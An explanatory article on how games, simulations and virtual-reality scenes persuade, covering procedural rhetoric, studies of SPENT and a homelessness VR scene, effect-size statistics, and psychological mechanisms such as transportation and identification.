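# Persuasion through AI-generated games, simulations and immersive scenes

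## What does it mean to persuade through an experience?

An "interactive experience" is a game, simulation or virtual scene whose course depends on what the user does. Interactive persuasion is the attempt to change what people believe, value or do by having them act inside one. Charities, advertisers, political parties and the US Army have all commissioned such works, and psychologists have tested some of them in controlled trials. A "generated experience" is an interactive experience whose code, scenes or responses come from an AI model.

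An essay, a chat and a film can each convey that poverty is hard to escape. An essayist states the claim and supports it with figures on rents and wages, and the reader silently agrees or objects. In a chat, the claim is still stated in words, but the person types questions and doubts, and each reply depends on them. A film-maker can leave the claim unstated. The viewer watches a mother choose between the dentist and the rent, and draws the conclusion from events that someone else selected and arranged.

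In a budgeting game, the recipient makes the spending choices. SPENT, a free browser game that an advertising agency made in 2011 for a charity in Durham, North Carolina, casts the player as an unemployed single parent who has to make $1,000 last 30 days. *Playing below the poverty line* (Roussos and Dovidio, 2016) describes a typical dilemma in which the player's car breaks down. A player who pays for the repair may be unable to pay the rent and face eviction, while one who takes the bus may arrive late too often and lose the job. In the paper's first experiment, 45% of players reached the end of the month, and none had saved enough for the next month's rent. The designers argue through the prices and consequences they wrote into the game, a method that the game designer Ian Bogost calls procedural rhetoric in *The Rhetoric of Video Games* (2008).

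In a headset scene, the surroundings and what happens to the user convey the claim. Herrera, Bailenson and colleagues built one that lasts about 15 minutes for *Building long-term empathy* (2018). The user starts in a flat after losing a job, cannot raise the rent, and moves into a car. There, the user has to turn and look around the seats to find a toothbrush. Then a police officer arrives, and the user loses the car too. In the last scene, the user rides a night bus to keep warm.

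Such formats are hard to compare fairly because changing the format tends to change the content too. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026) therefore keeps the content fixed. A language model presents the same arguments and facts about sustainability as an essay, a free-form chat, or a text game in which the player types a protagonist's actions. Each essay reader got one of twenty generated essays at random, so that a single good or bad essay could not decide the result. But keeping the content fixed means that the game has to make its arguments in words, whereas SPENT can make some of its arguments through its rules.

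Generative AI makes all this more pressing because it changes who can build an experience and how many versions they can build. An agency built SPENT with advice from case workers and people living in homeless shelters, and every player got the same game. Now one person can request a game in a few sentences, then request another version with a different hero or harsher prices for a different audience. There is little direct evidence on whether these games persuade anyone, because nearly all the trials so far used games and scenes that people made by hand. Research on AI persuasion has mostly studied text. In the nine studies in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), 10,101 participants either chatted with a model or read information cards.

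### Persuasion, teaching, manipulation and coercion

Miller and Levine, in *Persuasion*, define persuasion as an intentional act of communication that excludes force and achieves private acceptance. Both intention and acceptance matter for games. Bogost reads Animal Crossing, a cartoon village game, as a model of how debt and shopping feed each other. A player might come away warier of mortgages, but if the makers didn't intend that, the game influenced the player without anyone persuading them. As for acceptance, a SPENT player who skips a root canal to save money has only done what the rules reward. Persuasion happens if that player thinks differently about poor people after closing the browser.

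A teacher wants learners to gain knowledge or skills they can use as they please, while a persuader wants them to reach a particular conclusion. A flight simulator teaches, but SPENT, an online simulation of poverty, also tries to persuade. Hernández-Ramos, Bachen and colleagues (2019) note in *Experiencing Poverty in an Online Simulation* that it supplies facts about low-wage work and closes with a link to donate $10. Designers use "serious game" for any game made to teach, train or influence as well as entertain. A "persuasive game" is a serious game meant to change attitudes or behaviour.

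Manipulation is harder to define. Akbulut and colleagues treat it as a harmful subset of persuasion. They describe rational persuasion as offering facts and reasons that the other person can scrutinise, and manipulation as bypassing or weakening that person's capacity to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception, in their account, is the special case of deliberately causing a false belief. This definition is workable for an experiment, but philosophers have not agreed on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main proposals into those that see manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure, and finds gaps in each. For instance, if manipulation must be hidden, nagging and guilt trips do not count, since their targets notice them. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a chapter reviewing the same debate,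 raises the suspicion that no definition will capture it.

One of the encyclopedia's counterexamples is that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking are not obviously manipulative, even when the smoker learns nothing new from them. By the same reasoning, a virtual reality scene is not manipulative just because it is vivid or upsetting. It would be more clearly manipulative for a designer to set the odds of eviction at a level she knows to be false and let players take them for the real odds. Players would have trouble catching this because the odds are in code they never see, whereas a reader can look up a figure in an essay.

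The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control what a person does. In SPENT, the character faces eviction, but the player can quit at any moment without losing anything. An employer who threatened to fire staff unless they finished a game would be coercing them to play, but this wouldn't guarantee that they believed its message.

### What can change: knowledge, attitude, intention, behaviour

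Two trials of the same game can seem to disagree when they have measured different outcomes, such as knowledge, attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Knowledge, taken broadly, is what a person holds to be true, including beliefs about causes. *The Psychology of Attitudes and Persuasion* (2021) defines an attitude as an evaluation, which is how good or bad, welcome or unwelcome, someone finds a thing. Intention is what people plan to do. Behaviour is what they then do, which often doesn't match their knowledge, attitudes or intentions.

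Hernández-Ramos and colleagues randomly assigned 193 students to spend 15 minutes playing either SPENT, a game about scraping by for a month, or Free Rice, a general-knowledge quiz that earns rice for hungry people. Afterwards, the two groups held similar beliefs about what causes poverty, but SPENT players were more supportive of anti-poverty policies such as a higher minimum wage. They also donated slightly more of their $10 fee to a local charity, though that difference could plausibly be due to chance (p = .056). Yet only 23.2% of SPENT players signed a petition for a higher minimum wage, compared with 40.6% of quiz players. The researchers suggest that SPENT draws attention to individual choices and away from political remedies. The only collective action players can take in the game is to speak up for a union, which gets them fired.

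Herrera and colleagues found almost the reverse. Participants either entered the headset scene or read the same story and imagined living it. The two groups agreed about equally with a proposal for affordable housing (4.07 and 4.09 on a five-point scale), but 49 of 60 headset users signed a petition for it, compared with 35 of 57 readers. Intentions are no more reliable than attitudes for predicting behavior. Hernández-Ramos and colleagues cite an earlier study, by Neys and others, in which players of a poverty game did not do what they had said they would.

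### Interactivity, story and immersion

People often use "immersive" to cover three features of games that a designer can vary separately. Interactivity is how far users can influence the content in real time. Story is a sequence of events that happens to someone. Immersion is how well the equipment can sustain a "vivid illusion of reality", a phrase Herrera and colleagues quote.

Interactivity, story and immersion can each occur almost alone. An online rent calculator is interactive, since the balance changes when the user enters a lower wage, but it has no characters and doesn't surround the user. A printed account of an eviction tells a story without being interactive or immersive. A headset that shows an empty, motionless shelter dormitory is immersive, but the user can only look around, and nothing happens.

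Presence, the user's feeling of being in the depicted place, is a response to these features, not one of them. In the Herrera experiment, 34.4% of headset users described such a feeling unprompted, compared with 5.4% of readers. Hernández-Ramos and colleagues, however, used "presence" to mean how realistic the events seemed. On that measure, SPENT, a two-dimensional browser game made mostly of text, averaged 18.3 out of 21.

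Most comparisons change more than one feature at a time. Herrera's headset users had a more immersive device than the readers, but they could also handle objects and make choices, so either difference might have contributed to the extra signatures. The choices never altered the length or course of the scene, so it was less interactive than it looked. Roussos and Dovidio came closer to isolating interactivity by having some participants play SPENT while others watched a recording of someone else playing it. The story and screen were much the same for both groups, but the players reported more control over the outcomes than the watchers did (3.42 against 2.53 on a six-point scale).

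### How to read the trials

Roussos and Dovidio randomly assigned 227 online workers to play SPENT, watch the recording, or play Stop Disasters, a United Nations game about protecting a town from floods and other disasters. Random assignment means that the groups differ at the outset only by luck. The comparison group is just as important. In the Hernández-Ramos trial, SPENT players blamed poor people for their poverty a little less after playing than before (9.76, down from 10.39, on a scale from 4 to 20). But they did not differ reliably from the quiz players, so the drop is weak evidence that the game changed their views.

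What the trial can show depends on what the comparison group receives. Participants assigned to Stop Disasters spend ten minutes on a game that teaches nothing about poverty, so comparing them with SPENT players tests whether SPENT has any effect. The recording is an active control that delivers the same content as SPENT in another format, so it tests whether playing adds anything to seeing.

Participants rated their warmth towards poor people, homeless people and fast-food workers on a scale from 1 to 50. The average was 32.54 after Stop Disasters, 34.23 after playing SPENT and 36.30 after watching it. To compare such gaps across studies with different scales, researchers divide the difference between two groups by the spread of scores within them, the standard deviation. The result is an effect size, written d, g or SMD (standardised mean difference). The standard deviations for watching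 and for Stop Disasters were 10.42 and 9.13, which combine to about 9.80 if the groups are of equal size:

d = (36.30 − 32.54) / 9.80 ≈ 0.38

The same calculation for playing gives a d of about 0.18. By a common convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.38 means the average watcher scored higher than about 65% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

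A confidence interval gives the range of effects that are compatible with the data. After adjusting for gender, age, income and political leaning, Roussos and Dovidio estimated the benefit of watching at 4.03 points (95% interval 0.69 to 7.37) and the benefit of playing at 1.94 points (95% interval −0.97 to 4.85). The interval for playing includes both zero and 4.03, the estimated benefit of watching, so the trial was too small to tell whether playing does nothing or does about as much as watching. Their conclusion that playing had no positive effect on attitudes is therefore stronger than the data support.

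Later trials had mixed results. Dylan Wiwad, Lara Aknin and colleagues found that SPENT did shift beliefs about the causes of poverty, according to the press report *Research uses simulation game to alter beliefs about poverty* (2020). When results conflict, researchers can pool them in a meta-analysis. The usual method is a weighted average, as Deeks, Higgins and colleagues explain in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (2026). Each study's effect is weighted in proportion to 1/SE², where SE, the standard error, measures how imprecise the estimate is, so a study with a standard error of 0.1 counts four times as much as one with 0.2.

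An average can hide the fact that some games work and others do not. Statisticians call this variation between studies, beyond what chance would produce, heterogeneity. The usual summary of it is I²:

I² = τ² / (τ² + SE²) × 100%

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across studies and SE is the typical standard error within one. If both are 0.2, I² is 50%, meaning that half of the variance in the results reflects real differences. Rough guides call anything above 75% considerable. But I² is a proportion, and it rises as studies grow more precise. With the same τ and a standard error of 0.1, it is 80%, even though the games differ from one another as much as before. Deeks and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting a prediction interval, which estimates the range of the true effects. With an average effect of 0.3 and a τ of 0.2, about 95% of true effects would lie between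 −0.09 and 0.69, so one game might have no effect while another had twice the average effect.

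## How can the rules of a game make an argument?

In *Procedural Rhetoric*, the opening chapter of *Persuasive Games* (2007), Ian Bogost explains the theory behind the method SPENT's designers used. He starts from the fact that programmers write rules instead of drawing every scene in advance, and the computer follows those rules to produce many different outcomes.

Bogost claims that a designer can depict a process by building one that runs, whereas a writer can only describe it. His everyday example is a shop that takes back faulty goods within fourteen days. If a customer brings a broken DVD player to the counter too late and pleads, the clerk may make an exception. On the shop's website, a program compares two dates and rejects the return. The programmer could have written a different rule, such as one that waives the limit for regular customers. The strict rule reflects a choice about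 how to treat people, and customers discover that choice when their returns are rejected.

### The premise that the player supplies

Bogost borrows Aristotle's idea of the enthymeme, an argument in which the speaker leaves out one premise and the listener fills it in. For example, "We cannot trust this man, as he is a politician" persuades only someone who assumes that politicians are untrustworthy. Bogost argues that players can fill in a game's missing premise through their actions.

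Bogost illustrates this with a program that falls short, Freaky Flakes, which was meant to show children how advertisers try to influence them. On the website of the American children's broadcaster PBS Kids, the child designs a cereal box and reads tips, for instance that orange stimulates the appetite. But the program replies that the box looks great whatever the child picks, so the tips remain written claims that the child can't test. Bogost proposes a version with simulated children who buy some boxes and ignore others. A player could then add a superhero, see sales jump, and work out the advertiser's trick by testing it, although the designer would have planned that discovery.

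Animal Crossing, a game set in a cartoon village, is a longer example of the method. The player arrives with no money, and Tom Nook, a raccoon who runs the shop, provides a small house and a debt. The player pays it off by selling fish, fossils and fruit, and Nook then offers a larger house with a larger loan. The last loan is over 700,000 bells, the village currency. Bogost puts the price of a typical catch at 300 to 1,000 bells, so paying it off takes at least 700 ordinary catches. Bogost's five-year-old son wanted both furniture and a bigger house, and found that each made the other more necessary. Nook's shop grows from a shack into a department store as the player makes payments, while the neighboring animals keep their small houses and hardly shop.

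The rules show that debt enriches lenders without a character having to say so. But they also support a milder view of debt, because the designers left out compound interest. Bogost accepts that some players may come away more eager to own property than before.

Bogost designed Take Back Illinois for the state's House Republicans in 2004. In one part, the player has to raise public health to a target within a year by sending sick citizens to doctors. The player can also change the maximum that courts may award in malpractice cases for "noneconomic" harm, such as pain. If the maximum stays high, insurance becomes more expensive, doctors leave the state and their offices go dark. The player can't win without lowering the maximum, which was the candidates' policy. Bogost says that this doesn't "brainwash" players, who learn what the position is and can then accept or reject it. That defence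 depends on players noticing that the link between awards and departing doctors is the sponsor's claim. A player who loses three times and then wins by lowering the maximum has learned how the game works, but has no evidence that awards have the same effect in Illinois.

Players also need to be able to connect their actions with the results. Balance of the Planet, a 1990 game by Chris Crawford, has an elaborate model of the global environment, which players influence by moving sliders for taxes and spending. In *Procedural Rhetoric*, Bogost admires the model but finds that players struggle to keep track of their decisions or see the combined effects. He argues that adding more sliders or imitating real life more closely would not help, because designers draw attention to one part of a system by leaving the rest out.

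### Simulation rhetoric and September 12th

The game designer Gonzalo Frasca had made a related argument a few years earlier. His *Simulation versus Narrative* (2003) defines simulation as modelling one system through another that keeps some of the original's behaviour. For example, a photograph shows a plane's shape and colour, but in a flight simulator the plane also speeds up when the user adds power, and it can crash.

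Frasca illustrates this with stories about strikes. Émile Zola's novel Germinal ends with the miners defeated, and Ken Loach's film Bread and Roses ends with the janitors victorious. Both authors suggest that change is possible, but each can show only one outcome. The designer of a strike game can let the player win and also decide how hard winning is. Players who organise the strike repeatedly get a sense of the odds, so a pessimistic designer can convey that pessimism by making a win very unlikely, without stating it in the text.

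Frasca calls this simulation rhetoric. One weakness, which he does not dwell on, is that designers also make games difficult to keep them interesting, so a player who keeps losing may conclude that strikes are hopeless or may just decide they are bad at strategy games.

Frasca identifies four places where a designer's politics can enter a game. The most visible is what the game depicts, including its characters and settings. "Manipulation rules" determine what players can do, and "goal rules" determine what they must do to win. In The Sims, a game about running a household, players can form same-sex couples. Frasca takes this as a sign that the designers tolerate such couples but don't encourage them, since players gain no reward for it. In Grand Theft Auto III, players can kill prostitutes to get money. He finds this possibility disturbing, but very different from a game that players could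 win only by doing so. Finally, "meta-rules" determine whether players can alter the game itself, though the designer still decides which parts they can change.

In The McDonald's Videogame, by the Italian collective Molleindustria, the player manages pastures, a slaughterhouse, a restaurant and a head office. Bogost reports that nobody can succeed for long without growth hormones and lobbying campaigns. Having to use them supports the claim that the industry requires corruption. Other misdeeds, such as destroying villages for grazing land, support a claim about greed because they are optional and bring only marginal gains.

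Frasca applied his own ideas in September 12th, a free online game about the American "war on terror" released on 29 September 2003. It is set in a Middle Eastern town where terrorists and civilians walk the same streets. According to PopMatters' *September 12th, A Toy World*, a contemporary review, nobody can win or lose, and the player decides only whether to fire missiles and where. In his launch statement, preserved in The NEXT's *September 12th, A Toy World*, Frasca explains that a player who tries to kill terrorists will always kill civilians too. Other civilians mourn the dead and turn into terrorists, and after a couple of minutes terrorists fill the screen.

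The argument depends on how many new terrorists replace each one killed. Suppose each strike kills one terrorist and turns two mourners into new ones. Ten strikes would leave the town with ten more terrorists. If only one strike in two produced a new terrorist, ten strikes would leave five fewer. The player would then learn that bombing works, even though the town, the missiles and the mourning could look the same.

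Critics saw the slant of September 12th at once. Juul, in *Ideological Games*, complained of a "cartoonish clearness" and wanted a game that criticized both the war on terror and fundamentalist political Islam. Juul also relayed an observation that the terrorists in the game are very nice, which matters to the argument because holding fire seems to have no bad consequences for the player. Bernstein (2003), in *Simulation, or Propaganda*, admired the craft but had mixed feelings about the project. The makers told visitors openly that their games were biased. Players can therefore see that someone is trying to persuade them, much as readers of a political cartoon can, but they can't tell from playing whether the rate of replacement is even roughly right.

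### A tax game with one hidden number

An invented city game shows how much can depend on one hidden number. The player sets the tax rate t, and the program works out the city's revenue R:

R = 100 · t · (1 − e · t)

The 100 is the total income the city could tax if nobody left. The number e measures how readily taxpayers leave as the rate t rises, so e · t is the share of income that has gone. The designer sets e to 2 in one version and 0.625 in the other, and the player never sees it.

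| Tax rate | Income gone (e = 2) | Revenue (e = 2) | Income gone (e = 0.625) | Revenue (e = 0.625) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 12.5 | 15.6% | 21.1 |
| 40% | 80% | 8 | 25% | 30 |

Raising the tax rate from 25% to 40% cuts the first city's revenue by more than a third but increases the second city's by more than 40%. Suppose both versions show the same on-screen message: "Some taxpayers leave when taxes rise. Revenue depends on the rate and on how many people stay." The message is true in both games, so a fact-checker who read only the text would find nothing to correct and no difference between them. Yet players of the first game would learn that higher taxes ruin a city, while players of the second would learn that higher taxes fund it.

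The designer doesn't need an extreme value of e to reverse the lesson. For a move from any rate a to a higher rate b, the change in revenue is:

R(b) − R(a) = 100 · (b − a) · (1 − e · (a + b))

This is positive only if e is less than 1 / (a + b). For tax rates of 25% and 40%, the turning point is 1 / 0.65, or about 1.54. The tax rise lifts revenue from 15.6 to 16 when e is 1.5, but cuts it from 15 to 14.4 when e is 1.6.

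A designer could also change the lesson without changing the economics, by choosing the rate at which players start. Revenue peaks at a rate of 1 / (2e), which is 25% when e is 2. A player who starts that city at 10% and doubles the rate raises revenue from 8 to 12, while one who starts at 25% loses revenue with any increase.

She could also use what Frasca calls a goal rule. If players need revenue of 15 to keep the hospital open, a rate of 17% is enough when e is 0.625. When e is 2, revenue never exceeds 12.5, so the hospital closes whatever they do.

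Patient players can uncover some of this. Anyone who knows the formula can work out e from a single reading, since revenue of 12.5 at a rate of 25% means half the income has gone. Others could try a range of rates and trace the curve. But either method reveals only the value the designer chose. Players would need evidence from outside the game to learn how many taxpayers leave an actual city.

### What players absorb without seeing

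People worried about the assumptions built into game rules long before AI could generate games. SimCity, a city-building game released in 1989, had sold two million copies by 1994. That year, *Seductions of Sim* (Starr, 1994) asked whether a conservative or a liberal had decided how the game's cities respond to tax changes. While playing with his eleven-year-old daughter, Starr complained that the program was biased against mixing homes and shops. "It's just the way the game works," she told him. He had heard almost the same thing at the White House while working on President Clinton's health plan. When he criticised an assumption in the simulation that the Congressional Budget Office was likely to use to estimate the plan's cost, a colleague told him not to waste his breath.

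SimCity's designer, Will Wright, told Starr some of the assumptions behind the game. Cities exported 70% of their industrial output, while residents consumed 70% of the commercial output. A young city has few residents to sell to, so players have to begin with industry. Starr concluded that the game seemed to require a particular type of American city. When Starr asked about controversial choices, such as how taxes affect growth, Wright answered, "We go for game play." Wright also deliberately exaggerated effects because players would not notice many of them at their true size.

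A designer may choose a hidden number for reasons unrelated to politics, such as setting e = 2 because a city that empties dramatically is more fun to watch. The number still misleads a player who takes it seriously, even though nobody set out to persuade them.

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist of science at MIT, took up Starr's concern in The American Prospect. She interviewed Marcia, a tenth-grader who was proud of her skill at SimCity and recited her ten most useful rules, the sixth of which was "Raising taxes always leads to riots." Turkle found that Marcia, who had never written a program, had no way of asking how a designer might make higher taxes lead to social harmony instead. In terms of the tax game, Marcia had noticed the effect of a high e without realising that there was an e. Another player, thirteen-year-old Tim, happily played SimLife, a game about ecosystems, without knowing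 what an "orgot" was, even when the program displayed a message that something was eating his. He told Turkle that players didn't need to know that sort of thing.

These stories show that people can play well without understanding the model, but they are weaker evidence that players carry its assumptions into their politics. Marcia was listing tips for SimCity, and Turkle does not report what she thought about taxes in her own town. RealClearBooks' *Seeing Like a Simulation* (2024) opens with a former player who, at 20, believed dogmatically in mass transit and a nine percent tax rate. The writer calls these "gameplay beliefs" rather than political ones. Similarly, Starr was fairly relaxed about SimCity because its numbers were so plainly made up that its effects seemed to him no more real than points in a video game.

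Starr was harder on SimHealth, a game about American health policy, because its makers claimed to simulate actual proposals. He found basic errors of fact, and a framework in which a player who wanted more liberty had to accept less equality. Players could change some of the game's assumptions, but they could not question that trade-off.

The same would be true of the tax game if the designer added a slider for e. Players could then try a pessimistic and an optimistic view of taxpayers, but in both cases taxes would pay for nothing. The formula leaves out schools and roads, which might attract people to the city, and the slider can't add them.

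Starr's remedy was to have many transparent models, so that nobody trusts any single one too much. Wright thought players uncover the model by playing, and hoped they would eventually be able to change more of it. Turkle wanted schools to teach people to question simulations as they question texts, by asking who made them and why. She contrasted this with the easier responses of accepting simulations on their own terms or rejecting them altogether.

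### Do designers or players make the meaning?

All of this assumes that a game's rules convey something definite. The game scholar Miguel Sicart argues in *Against Procedurality* (2011) that Bogost and like-minded designers overstate this. He says they treat a game's meaning as already in its rules before anyone plays, so the player only activates it. Sicart replies that players bring their own values and politics. They negotiate rules, drop some and invent others, and often treat a game as an excuse to spend time with other people. In the tax game, for example, someone might raise the rate to 50% just to watch the last taxpayer leave.

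Sicart asks why designers would need to explain their games if the rules contained the meaning. Rod Humble made The Marriage to explain something about marriage through abstract rules alone, then published an explanation of the rules and what they meant. Jason Rohrer said that players could interpret his game Passage in many ways, but he published a statement about it too.

He also points out that the theory's supporters mostly favour examples of single-player games with few actions, where behaviour is easiest to predict, and complains that they rarely offer data on actual players. His deeper objection is moral. Drawing on the philosophers Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, he argues that designers who use play to deliver a message turn it into something like work, where somebody else has fixed the outcome.

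Defenders replied that Sicart had attacked too simple a version of the theory. *Sicart's 'Against Procedurality'*, a direct response to him, attributes the idea that meaning lies only in the rules to Sicart's reading of Bogost. First Person Scholar's *In Defense of Procedurality* disputes the charges that procedural rhetoric ignores the player and neglects story and aesthetics. Bogost's writing gives them some support. In *Procedural Rhetoric*, Bogost describes a "simulation gap" between the rules and the player's understanding, which players do considerable mental work to fill. Sicart knew of a similar idea in Bogost's earlier book but objected that players were still completing a meaning the designer had prepared.

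Others accepted much of the criticism but kept the theory as a tool. Buckenham, in *The usefulness of proceedurality*, largely agrees with Sicart but values the theory for giving designers a model of how to make a meaningful game. *Proceduralist Readings* argues that critics should show exactly which component of a game supports each part of the meaning they find in it. Sicart himself calls the approach fruitful and asks that every analysis of a game's rules come with one of how people play. The argument was still current in 2023, when *Labour and Love*, a study of the game Spiritfarer, discussed Bogost and Sicart together.

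Much of the disagreement goes away once we separate what a game's rules do from what players conclude. The code determines what happens when a player raises the tax rate to 40%, and anyone with access to the code can check it. But one player may conclude that taxes are harmful, and another that the designer rigged the game. Designers control the rules but can only influence what players conclude. SPENT is a warning, because its rules may have turned players away from political remedies. Sicart is right that we can't tell what players will believe just by reading the rules, but his essay doesn't measure their beliefs either.

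### Old games with new pictures

The rules of many games about serious subjects convey little about those subjects. In Congo Jones and the Raiders of the Lost Bark, which the Rainforest Foundation sponsored, the player is a monkey who leaps between platforms, dodges flying chainsaws and finally defeats the president of the World Bank. Bogost points out that the designers took the rules from games like Super Mario Bros. and added deforestation as a theme. Players learn who the villain is, but the jumping and dodging do not explain why the bank supported logging or how anyone might oppose it. P.o.N.G., by the art collective Global Arcade, is a copy of the tennis-like arcade game Pong in which players bat words such as "neoliberalism" back and forth.

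A simple way to tell whether a game's message comes from its rules or from its pictures and words is to change one part and see what happens to the message. If the chainsaws in Congo Jones became fireballs, a player would still jump in the same way but the message about forests would disappear, so it comes from the pictures. If e in the tax game went from 2 to 0.625, the message would reverse even with the same pictures and words, so it comes from the rules.

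A game that borrows its rules from other games can still make an argument. In Tax Avoiders, a 1982 game for the Atari console, players run around collecting dollar signs and dodging red tape, which is familiar play, but its makers added rules about tax. An audit always costs the player half their income, while an accountant charges a small fee and always has new tax shelters to offer. Players who want to become millionaires soon learn to pay the accountant.

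New pictures can also change a game's politics without changing its rules. Frasca imagines redrawing the characters in Quake, a shooting game, so that it becomes a fight between Israelis and Palestinians. He thinks this would make it a completely different game ideologically. Even basic rules may carry some meaning, though. *On the Maintenance of Meaning* cites the scholar Noah Wardrip-Fruin's view that even a collision between two objects communicates something. A game with new pictures may therefore persuade people, but mainly by association, as a poster might.

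The Landlord's Game and Monopoly, the board game that grew out of it, show that rules can make similar-looking games very different. In both, players move around similar boards and deal in property. In Monopoly, players buy up land and try to bankrupt one another with rent. The Landlord's Game was meant to argue against land monopoly and for the single tax on land proposed by the economist Henry George. In the version Bogost discusses, players can only rent properties, so nobody can become the landlord who owns the board.

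## Why might acting change a mind when reading does not?

Sicart complained that theorists of procedural rhetoric rarely offer data on actual players. Psychologists now have some data, and several explanations of how playing through a situation could change someone's views. The player may become absorbed in a story, identify with a character, feel present in a place, feel that a virtual body is their own, or reach a conclusion unaided. A single game can produce all of these effects at once, so the most useful evidence comes from cases where the explanations predict different results.

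### Absorption in a story

Researchers call absorption in a story "transportation". In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), Green and Brock describe it as a combination of attention, emotion and mental imagery. An absorbed reader has little attention left for counter-arguing, or thinking of objections, and little wish to stop and do it. Stories also contain fewer explicit claims. A reader can dispute the sentence "rents have risen faster than wages", but a scene where a mother counts coins at a till contains no such claim. The designers of an HIV-prevention site for men in China relied on both points, as they explain in *Web-Based Behavioral Intervention Utilizing Narrative Persuasion for HIV Prevention*.

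If this explanation is right, anything that breaks absorption should weaken the effect. In one of Green and Brock's experiments, with 69 readers, the more absorbed readers found fewer false notes in a story. That could mean that people who already agree with a story are more easily absorbed in it. But in another experiment, with 258 readers, Green and Brock used reading instructions to make some people less absorbed, and those people's beliefs matched the story less closely afterward.

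Stories reduce resistance to persuasion, but only slightly. Ratcliff and Sun (2020), in *Overcoming resistance through narratives*, pooled nine experiments and found that stories met less resistance than other messages (d = −0.21). Across 25 studies, people who were more engaged in a story also resisted it less, but the correlation was only −.13. Differences in engagement are therefore associated with less than 2% of the variation in resistance (r² = 0.017).

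The effect also does not appear everywhere. *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects* reports that the same story produced different patterns of transportation and counter-arguing in three groups of people. *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* found no persuasive effect from fiction about conspiracies. One reason may be that people bring their own experience to a story. Green and Appel (2024) note in *Narrative Transportation* that people whose experience contradicts a story may become critical and stop being absorbed in it. A landlord who has lost money on unpaid rent might react this way to SPENT.

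### Taking a role

Identification means temporarily losing awareness of oneself and taking on a character's perspective and goals. A SPENT player who identifies with the single parent wants the rent money and feels each setback as the parent would. The player may then judge poor people more by their circumstances, as the player would judge himself or herself. Film viewers can also identify with a character, but a game assigns the player a role and has the player solve the character's problems.

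*Empowering Stories* predicts that transportation, or absorption in a story, matters more when the message lies in the story as a whole, and that identification matters more when a character expresses the message. Games could provide another test of the two mechanisms by having two people play through the same strike, one as the factory owner and the other as the union organiser. If transportation persuades them, both should move towards the moral of the story, whereas if identification does, their views should move apart.

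Designers often combine identification and transportation. *Counter‐narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation*, a review of programmes against extremism, reports that Alhabash and Wise used role play in a video game to make people persuade themselves through both. If the game succeeded, that alone would not show which of the two was responsible.

Engelbrecht, van der Laan and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Procedural Rhetoric and Narrative Content*, came closer to isolating identification. They had 149 students play a board game about alcohol addiction. Some read a first-person story between rounds, while others read similar facts about students in general. The story raised identification (4.81 against 4.41 on a seven-point scale), and players who identified more felt more at risk of addiction (r = .30). But the story readers as a group felt hardly more at risk than the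 others (2.29 against 2.23). The correlation may exist because students who already worried about their drinking found it easier to identify with a drinker.

### Being there, and having another body

Presence is the feeling of being in a scene, and sometimes of being there with someone else. It may persuade through memory. In a scene about homelessness, someone who feels present when a police officer knocks on the car window may later remember the knock as something that happened to them. When they next think about the issue, they may draw on that memory as they would on personal experience, which people tend to trust more than reports.

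If this explanation is right, a headset should have a stronger and longer-lasting effect than a flat screen showing the same story with the same choices. Weeks later, headset users should also describe what they did in the car, while screen users describe what they saw. Herrera's headset users reported more presence and signed more petitions than readers did, which fits the explanation, but signatures can't show how people remembered the scene.

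Presence is hard to measure separately from absorption. Green and Appel cite a review in which Pianzola found considerable overlap between 23 questionnaires (484 questions in total) on presence, absorption and related states. One common measure of engagement with stories covers the sensation of being there, which people can also have when reading a paperback. A high presence score may therefore partly reflect absorption.

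Embodiment is the feeling that a virtual body is one's own. In a headset, users can look down and see a body of a different age or skin colour that moves when they move. The theory is that they come to treat this body as part of themselves, and some of their goodwill towards themselves then extends to people who look like that body. If so, making the virtual arms lag behind the real ones should weaken the effect on attitudes, even if the room and story stay the same. Transportation and self-persuasion give no particular reason to expect the lag to matter.

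In a trial, Gerling, Mandryk and others gave players of Birthday Party, their game about disability, either wheelchair-based controls or an ordinary controller. The type of control changed how the game affected attitudes, which suggests that what players do with their bodies can matter even without the feeling that a virtual body is theirs.

### Conclusions people reach themselves

Self-persuasion is the psychological counterpart of Bogost's enthymeme. The player tries something, sees what happens and works out a general lesson. Because nobody stated the lesson, the player has no speaker to distrust and may defend the idea as their own.

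On this account, players should change their minds more than people who watch the same events, because watchers can't test anything. The evidence is mixed. In the Roussos and Dovidio trial, people who watched SPENT felt at least as warm towards the poor afterwards as people who played it. But Engelbrecht and colleagues cite an experiment by Khalil and others in which students who steered a tiny robot through a body to destroy cancer cells felt more at risk of cancer than students who only saw pictures of the game.

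Such comparisons add or remove interaction altogether, which also changes how busy and entertained people are. A better test would have everyone play and vary only the game's rules between groups. If players are drawing conclusions from what happens in the game, their beliefs should differ with the rules, even when the story and pictures stay the same.

### Careful and shortcut processing

That test also matters for a broader theory, the elaboration likelihood model. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) summarises the model, which holds that people process persuasive messages by two routes. On the central route, which they take when they have both the motivation and the ability to think, they consider the arguments carefully. On the peripheral route, they rely on shortcuts, such as whether the speaker seems credible or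 the message feels pleasant.

JoVE, a publisher of science videos, describes the classic experiment behind the model, which varied the quality of the arguments, the expertise of the source and how much the topic affected the listener. People rely more on the quality of the arguments when the topic affects them personally, and more on the source's expertise when it doesn't. A game offers similar shortcuts, such as polished graphics or a trusted charity's logo.

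Hölbling and colleagues also describe the persuasion knowledge model, in which people who recognise an attempt to persuade them may resist or reinterpret the message, and often examine it more carefully. For example, a player of Take Back Illinois who learns that House Republicans commissioned it may start to wonder whether malpractice awards really drive doctors away.

People also resist messages that seem to threaten their freedom, a reaction called reactance. *Message effects on psychological reactance*, which pooled results from 28 articles, found more reactance when the language was more threatening to freedom (r = .20). A game may help avoid reactance because it can steer players without telling them what they must think. But players who discover that only one policy lets them win may feel just as pressured.

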